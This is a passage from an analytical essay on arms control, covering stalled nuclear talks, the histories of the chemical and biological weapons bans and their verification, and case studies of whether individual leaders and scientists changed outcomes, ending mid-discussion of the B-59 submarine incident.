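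Technology is not the main obstacle here. The United States and Russia limited long-range missiles for decades, and these missiles are in the category Vaynman and Volpe consider easiest to limit. They accept that China may be unwilling to negotiate until it catches up, and expect that dual-use technology would then be only a small obstacle to a deal on missiles. But catching up could take a long time, and all three countries might have much larger arsenals by then.

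For a while, informal restraint seemed possible. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked about a future agreement. In August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. On 20 October, the Kremlin called for urgent talks.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump said that they were in a unique position to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear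 risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement does not limit arsenals, and Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) notes that it sets no dates or procedures for the dialogue. China's agreement to take part is new, but it is much easier for states to discuss nuclear risks than to accept limits on their weapons.

Vaynman's theory gives only modest grounds for hoping for an agreement now. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, reads Vaynman's book as advice to look for openings in times of rapid change and mistrust, including the present. But Putin and Xi have been in power for many years, so Washington has had little new reason to doubt its view of either. Most of the recent political change has been in the United States, which may make Moscow and Beijing less certain about American intentions. Vaynman predicts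 that such uncertainty would make them want a formal agreement with strong inspections, but neither has publicly asked for one.

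## Comparing the bans on chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are both outright bans, but only the chemical ban has an inspection body, the OPCW. Inspections alone do not determine how well a ban works. The chemical ban has the better record of destroying weapons, but armies have used chemical weapons much more often than biological ones, even after the inspections began.

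### The first bans on gas

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments promised not to use shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and the political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The promise applied only to wars between the states that had made it, and lapsed if any other state joined the fighting.

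In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. The gas came from cylinders rather than shells, so German officials could say that they had kept to the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles. They also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by the end of the war it had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

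Chance played a large part in the next ban. After the war the chemical industry wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. Opponents of gas repeated their claims. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but the ban became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

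The 1925 Geneva Protocol did not forbid states to make or store chemical or biological weapons. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use gas first. Italy ratified the Protocol and then used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas against China.

### Why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other

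Most governments expected gas attacks in the Second World War, and Britain issued masks to tens of millions of civilians. In 1939 Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. Both kept large stocks, but neither used them on the battlefield. A general reluctance to kill with gas does not explain Germany's restraint, since Germany murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps.

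Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side warned the other that it would reply in kind. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against Soviet troops. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had done so. Only Germany had nerve agents, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

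The table compares some conflicts in which at least one side had poison gas. Its retaliation entries for the Pacific and Korea follow Price and Tannenwald.

| Conflict | Could the target reply with gas? | Did the attacker use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain and France, 1915 | Within months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
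| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No serious threat | No |
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | No serious threat | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Not at first | Yes |

Three of the five targets that could not readily retaliate suffered gas attacks, so being unable to retaliate was dangerous but did not always lead to an attack. Price and Tannenwald emphasize American restraint in the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Their longer list of wars without gas is somewhat too broad, because it includes Vietnam, where American forces used large amounts of tear gas.

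They also ask why leaders should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with bombs. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each knew the other could retaliate. Fear can also encourage a first strike, since commanders on both sides believed that gas worked best as a surprise.

Another explanation is that gas has low military value. It depends on the weather, takes up space on supply lines, and is easier to defend against than most weapons. But military staffs still saw some use for it. A 1939 British review predicted that chemical troops would do more than they had in the previous war. In July 1944 British planners thought gas might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled in Italy or France.

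Germany's military incentive to use gas also grew during the war. Gas slows fast-moving operations, so it suited the German army much better during its retreat in 1944 than during its advance in 1940. Germany still did not use it. By then Allied bombers could easily have retaliated against German cities, which supports the retaliation explanation.

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) gives more weight to the beliefs of the armed forces. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Both thought all three methods militarily useful, but only the limit on gas lasted. Legro argues that each armed service has settled beliefs about how to fight a war. Officers treat an enemy's accidental violation as a provocation if the forbidden weapon suits those beliefs, and otherwise look for reasons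 to ignore it.

Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers had resented the civilian chemists who came with it in the First World War, and they tended to look down on technical work. The German army relied on speed and encirclement, which gas made harder.

The German army played down reports of enemy gas attacks early in the Second World War. In 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In 1941, the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the army conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb.

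The worst accident came in December 1943, when German aircraft attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the news. When they could no longer keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. In August 1940, by contrast, German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force (RAF), which had long believed in strategic bombing, responded by attacking Berlin.

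Legro compared the predictions of four theories in seven cases of submarine, air and gas warfare. The cultural theory was right in all seven. The standard theory of military organisations, which holds that they always push for escalation, was right in three. The theories based on the confusion of battle and on mutual fear were each right in two. However, Legro devised the cultural theory himself and judged the cases knowing how each had ended.

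Culture is also hard to separate from fear. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because it thought India was vulnerable to a gas attack. Legro replies that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

The last explanation is a taboo, a shared belief that using a weapon is unacceptable even when it would be useful. Price and Tannenwald accept that leaders held back because they feared retaliation and their armies were unprepared, but argue that the taboo underlies both reasons. Treaties and public disgust had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon, so armies neglected it. The treaties had also marked gas as a special threshold, which made leaders dread a gas war more than other kinds of destruction.

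Some evidence counts against this. In July 1944 Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider using gas on Germany and dismissed the moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, and the RAF in particular did not want to give up bomber space for a weapon it trusted less than explosives and incendiaries. Legro found that officers' complaints about gas were also mostly practical, not moral.

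The taboo seems to have been weaker outside Europe. Italy defended its war by saying that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation, and Price and Tannenwald conclude that European powers held each other to a standard they did not apply in colonial wars. But the countries Europeans called uncivilised also had no gas to retaliate with, so fear of retaliation would produce the same pattern.

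Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason neither Britain nor Germany deliberately chose to use gas, and military culture probably explains why accidents did not end that restraint. Low military value seems less important, because planners kept finding uses for gas. The taboo is the hardest cause to judge, and it would have had most of its effect years earlier, on what armies prepared to do. These causes overlapped, so removing one might have changed little while the others remained.

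### Iraq's use of gas and the convention that followed

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. UN investigators had confirmed the use of gas by 1984. The Security Council condemned it but imposed no penalty, and several governments that could have punished Iraq feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas.

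Price and Tannenwald nevertheless see evidence that the taboo had grown stronger. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no worse than artillery. During the US Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed called gas more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq did not make this argument. It admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, and then said it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory.

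This shows that Iraqi leaders knew other governments disapproved, but not that the disapproval saved anyone, because Iraq went on using gas for about five years. Leaders may respond to a taboo by lying about a weapon rather than giving it up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993 and which took effect in 1997, went much further than the Protocol by forbidding members to make or keep chemical weapons as well as to use them. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, and any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

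Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated a whole declared category of weapons of mass destruction under inspection. But the two largest owners had already decided that they could do without chemical weapons, so the inspectors mainly confirmed that decision and did not have to force it. The inspections also posed less risk to the owners' security than usual, since a depot that a state is emptying holds few secrets worth protecting.

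The inspectors could verify only what members had declared. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, a year after Russia's announcement, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Russia denies responsibility. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and no inspection system is likely to find so little.

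### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia that Syria should join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Foreign ships carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals the following year.

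Price (2013) argued soon after the attack that it was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the Syrian war denied using gas and much of the world reacted with outrage. Events over the next few years only partly supported this view. Syria's government continued to deny using chemical weapons, but a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed it for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had also dropped the chlorine at Douma.

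Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation in 2017. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights. None of this removed the hidden weapons. That became possible when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new government willingly admitted inspectors. Syria destroyed 42 leftover munitions in August 2026 and has regained its rights as a member, according to the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

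The latest findings concern tear gas in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reported that in May 2024 the OPCW considered the allegations against Russia "insufficiently substantiated". In November the OPCW (2024) published the first confirmed result. Two laboratories working separately had found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front. In February the OPCW (2025) reported CS or related chemicals in every grenade from two other positions.

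Chemistry World interpreted the first result as confirmation that Russian forces had probably used CS. The laboratories could establish what was in the samples but not who had dropped the grenade. Ukraine conducted its own investigation to try to establish this, and gave the results to the convention's members in November 2026. The investigation traced the grenade from a Russian state manufacturer through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The UK government said that the OPCW's staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods met their own standards.

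Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russia used munitions with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. The OPCW has tested samples from only a few of these. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemicals including chloropicrin, a choking agent (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*).

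Russia has faced minor diplomatic consequences. It failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*). The tear gas CS is far less deadly than sarin, but Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and into gunfire. Frequent use of a mild agent may weaken the ban more than a single massacre would, because each use provokes less outrage.

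### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, so the United States had little to lose by signing. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

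The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention but began to expand its biological weapons programme soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially produced civilian medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither government could easily have proved its compliance to the other.

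In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it never made a formal complaint to the Security Council. Some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible.

The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question after the Soviet Union collapsed. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April. At least 66 people died, and many more might have if the wind had blown north, over most of the city.

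The outbreak raised suspicions, but defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale, which surprised Western intelligence. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories.

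The largest known violation of any of these treaties, the Soviet biological weapons programme, lasted nearly two decades. Inspectors might have shortened it, but the Sverdlovsk laboratory was on a military base, where the Soviet Union would have resisted visits. Even in Iraq, where UN inspectors had extraordinary powers, it took a defector to expose much of the biological programme.

### Whether law or know-how limited biological weapons

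Despite the Soviet violation, biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, credits the convention with a major part in this success. Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists suggest that a lack of hands-on know-how limited the programmes more than law did.

Her argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Much of it is spread across experienced teams, with each member knowing part of the work. A government that obtains documents or hires one former weapons scientist therefore gets much less than it may expect. The skill also fades when a team breaks up, so a programme cannot stop for ten years and resume where it left off.

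Comparing the American and Soviet programmes partly separates the effect of know-how from the effect of law. No treaty bound the American programme, because the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, yet progress was still slow and expensive. The Soviet programme became illegal when the convention took effect that year, but it kept growing. The need for know-how therefore slowed the two superpowers, while the law did little to restrain them. Both still eventually built weapons that their own experts considered usable.

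The law may also have made the know-how problem worse, because a banned programme has to work in secret. The Soviet Union kept its institutes apart and gave many of them civilian cover stories, which probably made it harder for them to learn from one another. Some of the apparent technical difficulty may therefore be an effect of the ban.

Interviews with weapons scientists provide little evidence about countries that never had a programme. Some governments may have decided against one because the convention made the weapons disreputable, others because their officers saw no use for them or their scientists thought the work too difficult. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, self-selection makes it hard to identify the cases where the law might have mattered most. Guthrie's claim could be right about these countries even if Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the programmes that existed.

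The disagreement matters because know-how can become easier to acquire without anyone breaking a treaty. In August 2026 the chair of the current talks on the convention, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, pointed to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Designing a virus takes only part of the practical knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley describes, but it used to require experts too.

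### The talks on verification

Governments have been trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than thirty years. According to CBW Events, a group of government experts reported on 21 possible measures in 1993 and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. A second group then tried to write a legally binding agreement, but failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that the proposed visits would not catch cheats. They also said that the visits would expose the secrets of companies and of defensive research, an example of the transparency–security trade-off.

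The trade-off is particularly bad in biology because the same laboratory can study a disease to prevent it or to spread it, and the difference may lie mostly in what its staff intend. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that evidence of a violation will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments would have to make a political judgement. According to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), governments rely for now on the bare legal duty to comply, political commitments such as annual exchanges of information, and voluntary measures.

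In 2022 the members set up a new working group to consider improvements, "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the mandate in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They gave it 60 days of meetings, including 10 for compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The group failed to adopt a report in 2025. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* attributes this to procedural deadlock, and also notes that the United States has invited other countries to join a project on using artificial intelligence for verification.

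By the end of August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to the official count in CBW Events. That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because the members decide by consensus. One refusal can stop the whole report, and no paragraph binds anyone until they all accept the report. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Exporters and importers also disagree about when a state may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains.

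The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the members in 2027. Even if it succeeds, there will be no inspectors, and the draft would create another working group to continue discussing verification. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that began the process, warned in August that without an agreement it "risks imploding".

### What the three weapons have in common and where they differ

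| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high, mainly as a deterrent | Moderate against people without protection, low against well-equipped troops | Doubtful in battle, because the effects are slow and hard to control |
| Difficulty for a state | High, mainly because of the material | Lowest of the three | High, mainly because of the know-how |
| Ease of inspection | Good for declared material, poor for hidden sites | Good for declared stocks, poor for small amounts | Poor |
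| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with inspections and five recognised nuclear powers | Convention of 1993, a complete ban with inspections | Convention of 1972, a complete ban without inspections |
| Spread | Nine states | All declared stocks destroyed, some hidden weapons remain | One vast secret programme and several smaller ones, present number uncertain |
| Use in war since 1945 | None | Repeated, including in Iran, Iraq and Syria | No confirmed large-scale use |

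No nuclear, chemical or biological weapon has caused a catastrophe for civilisation. Comparing the three gives almost no evidence about why, because a cause cannot be tested on an outcome that never varies. The comparison is more useful for explaining the spread and use of these weapons.

Comparing the two bans can show whether restraint in using a weapon depends on inspections. Only the chemical ban has inspectors, yet states have used chemical weapons repeatedly since 1945 and biological weapons hardly at all. A weapon can therefore go unused without inspections, and Syria shows that inspections are not enough to prevent use. Inspections might still have reduced the use of chemical weapons, which are easier to make than biological weapons and would perhaps have killed more people if there had been no inspections.

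States can sign a ban without obeying it. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspections do seem to make a difference to possession, because other governments could watch Russia and the United States destroy their declared chemical weapons but had to take the Soviet Union's word that it had no biological ones. This is a stronger argument that inspections show whether states have disarmed than that they cause states to disarm.

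The effects of difficulty and military value are much harder to separate. Biological weapons are both difficult to develop and unattractive to most commanders, and either fact could explain why states rarely use them. Nuclear weapons show that difficulty does not deter a government that wants a weapon badly enough. Chemical weapons are the easiest of the three to make, yet most states do without them. This suggests that low military value, law or stigma helps to restrain them, but the three records are not enough to determine how much each matters.

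All three kinds of weapon carry some stigma, so the taboo cannot easily explain why their records differ. It may explain why states use all of them less often than military planners would recommend, but testing that would require a comparable weapon without any stigma. The closest are firebombs and other conventional weapons, which states have used freely, but they differ from weapons of mass destruction in many other ways.

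The three cases are also not independent. The United States could give up biological and then chemical weapons more easily because it kept nuclear ones. Several Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal. Egypt has refused to join the chemical convention largely for this reason, so its absence is evidence about nuclear rivalry in the Middle East as much as about the chemical ban.

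## Testing whether individual decisions changed the outcome

### The substitution test

German generals overlooked a Polish gas attack in 1939, and other German generals would probably have done the same because of their army's habits. Some other decisions about weapons of mass destruction seem to have depended much more on who made them. The test is to ask whether somebody else in the same post, with the same information, would probably have acted differently, and if so, whether later events would have undone the difference.

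This is Northcott's comparison, with the likely replacement as the alternative cause. For a person who may have prevented a disaster, a simple version is:

strength of the person = r × l

Here r is the chance that the replacement would have acted differently, and l is the chance that nothing later would have stopped the disaster. If r is 0.9 and l is 0.1, the person lowered the probability of disaster by 9 percentage points. Someone much easier to replace, with an r of 0.3, lowered it by the same amount if l was also 0.3.

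The Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project show why l matters. Few others in their posts would have passed on the secrets, so r was high. But Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet Union would have had its bomb within another year or two without the spies. They therefore probably changed little besides the date of the first Soviet test.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

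Leo Szilard began applying for British patents on the chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 he assigned one to the Admiralty to keep it secret. Secrecy was easy before chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, because nobody, including Szilard, yet knew of an element that would sustain the reaction.

Early in 1939 Szilard asked physicists in several countries to hold back any results relevant to a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, thought the danger remote but reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree, and in April it published evidence that each splitting uranium atom released several neutrons, enough in principle to split more atoms. Within days two German scientists told their war ministry that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any in use. The Americans then published their own results.

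Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had started. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that got American journals to hold back papers on uranium. Fermi, again at Szilard's urging, did not publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves in 1941, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think the Germans would have corrected their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. Others think the Germans knew that purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

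Szilard was hard to replace in early 1939, when very few physicists wanted secrecy, but a single refusal in Paris undid the effort. By 1940 many others supported secrecy, so it depended less on him. Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt may have had more effect, but Bostrom notes that the American government also needed nudging from the British, who might have persuaded it without the letter. Once the Manhattan Project existed, the scientists lost most of their influence. Szilard argued for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government dropped it on cities.

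### Two leaders who gave up weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did so against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to keep at least part of the programme. But his defence secretary had asked for a policy review, and scientific advisers recommended giving the weapons up. Britain had already proposed a treaty. The programme was also unpopular, partly because a nerve gas test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep the year before.

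Without Nixon, the president would probably have been Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election by less than one percentage point of the popular vote. Humphrey had supported arms control for years and would have heard much the same advice. But he might have preferred to wait for a treaty, since a Democrat who disarmed first risked looking weak. Nixon therefore probably renounced the weapons earlier and more completely than Humphrey would have. No later president revived the programme, so that difference lasted, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union.

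South Africa's disarmament seems at first to have depended more on one person. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and within months ordered the country's six bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to the public in 1993. His predecessor, P. W. Botha, had kept the bombs and gave up the party leadership only because of a stroke, and de Klerk won the contest to replace him as leader by eight votes.

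However, the reasons for having the bombs were disappearing. Cuban troops had agreed to leave neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. Botha's government had already begun to talk about joining the treaty. Barend du Plessis, whom de Klerk narrowly beat, was also a reformer and would have faced the same situation. Many white politicians may also have disliked leaving nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. De Klerk probably made a large difference compared with a healthy Botha, but a small one compared with du Plessis. Du Plessis was the more likely replacement in 1989, so by this test de Klerk deserves less credit than he usually gets.

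### A. Q. Khan and the spread of centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and soon ran the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a weapon design.

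Pakistan would probably have built its own bomb without Khan, but later. Bhutto had decided in 1972 to build one, before Khan offered to help, and the country's atomic energy commission was working on plutonium and on the weapon itself.

The sales are a stronger case. Hardly anyone else had the designs, the suppliers and so little supervision. Some of the sales had little lasting effect, because Libya gave up its programme in 2003 and North Korea's first test used plutonium. But Iran's first centrifuges used a Pakistani design, and the programme that grew out of them produced the stockpile that inspectors can no longer find. When Khan confessed on television in 2004, he said he had acted alone. Many analysts doubt that he did, because the network shipped large equipment abroad for years, which would have been difficult without help from the Pakistani army.

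The cases of Khan and Szilard suggest that one person can spread a technology much more easily than contain it, because anyone who knows a secret can sell it, even if everyone else keeps it.

### Research on leaders as a cause

Byman and Pollack describe two reasons why political scientists have often been reluctant to treat individuals as causes. Some scholars think that the international system, domestic politics and institutions outweigh the influence of any one leader. Others accept that individuals sometimes matter but think they differ too much to generalize about. Byman and Pollack consider this both too modest and too arrogant.

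The political scientist Jacques Hymans proposed one such general conclusion in 2006. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) explains that it concerns how leaders see their own nation in relation to a rival. Leaders may see the rival as an opponent that has little in common with their nation, or as more like a competitor in sport. They may also think their nation is the rival's equal or better, or accept a lower status. Hymans argues that "oppositional nationalists", who see a hostile rival and think their own nation is at least its equal, are the most committed to getting the bomb, because they feel both fear and pride. But his evidence came from only four countries: Argentina, Australia, France and India.

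Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, tested a different trait on 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They asked whether each leader had ever taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government, including a colonial or occupying one. They expected former rebels to value national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection, and accept more risk. Each observation covered one leader in one year (a leader-year), and the statistical model controlled for civil war, alliances, wealth, treaty membership, how the leader came to power, and other factors.

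Former rebels had a nearly 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for other leaders in the same circumstances. Both figures are for the start of a leader's time in power, when programmes are most likely to begin. Over the whole period, leaders were pursuing a bomb in only about 3 per cent of leader-years.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz also used their model to run a version of the substitution test. In 1974 West Germany's new chancellor was Helmut Schmidt, who had never been a rebel, and the model put the chance of a West German weapons programme at 28 per cent. With a former rebel in Schmidt's place and everything else the same, the chance rose to 76 per cent. *Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2015), a later summary of their research, reports the same test for Ukraine in 1994, where a former rebel would have raised the chance from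 9 to 38 per cent.

These calculations are reliable only if nothing else about the country would change along with the leader. Schmidt's predecessor, Willy Brandt, seems to meet the definition of a rebel because he had worked underground against the Nazi government, yet his government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This exception suggests that 76 per cent is much too high, although a single case cannot refute a claim about probabilities.

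The list of leaders who pursued the bomb has another problem. Of the 41 leaders on it, 29 were former rebels, but 14 of those 29 governed France or Yugoslavia. France had seven heads of government between 1954 and 1959, and nearly every prominent French politician of that generation had some link to the wartime Resistance. The weapons programme continued under all seven. This is better evidence that a programme can survive frequent changes of leader than that each leader was decisive.

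Fuhrmann and Horowitz anticipated much of this, and their result held when they left out the French leaders, counted each leader only once, or compared leaders only within the same country. The last check controls for all of a country's permanent characteristics, but it uses only 621 of the 6,949 observations because it drops every country that never pursued a bomb. It also cannot control for temporary conditions, such as a new threat, that might both bring a former rebel to power and create a demand for the bomb.

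India shows how easily the effects of leaders can be confused with the effects of events. Lal Bahadur Shastri, a former rebel, began the Indian explosives programme in 1964. His predecessor, Jawaharlal Nehru, whom Fuhrmann and Horowitz also count as a rebel, had not pursued a bomb. But China carried out its first nuclear test a few months after Nehru died, and the test might have changed Nehru's mind too.

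Matsuura and colleagues studied a different experience, education abroad, over the same years. Leaders who had studied in the West were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those who had studied in a Western country with nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. However, only 16 countries pursued nuclear weapons in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, and researchers who test enough traits on so few countries will find some that fit by chance.

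Leaders' backgrounds probably have some effect on whether a country seeks nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a sustained effort to build them without its leader's support. But a different leader might also have supported the effort, and the statistics are too rough to show otherwise in any particular case.

### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the best-known story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it.

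No document from the time confirms this, and the people who described it later did not all see the same things.

| Source | Position in 1962 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Radio intelligence officer on B-59 | Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo while still under water, and Arkhipov calmed him |
| Vasily Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Aircraft blinded and shocked Savitsky after the submarine surfaced; nothing about the torpedo or his own part |
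| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of another submarine, B-4 | Savitsky called for a dive and for the torpedo after surfacing, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko | Torpedo officer on B-59 | Savitsky called for the torpedo both before and after surfacing |

Arkhipov gave his account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The translation, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, switching on powerful searchlights and firing past the submarine. Arkhipov says Savitsky might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or beside it. "That is war," he says. He was answering a newspaper article that he thought defamed Soviet commanders, so he had a reason to leave out anything embarrassing.

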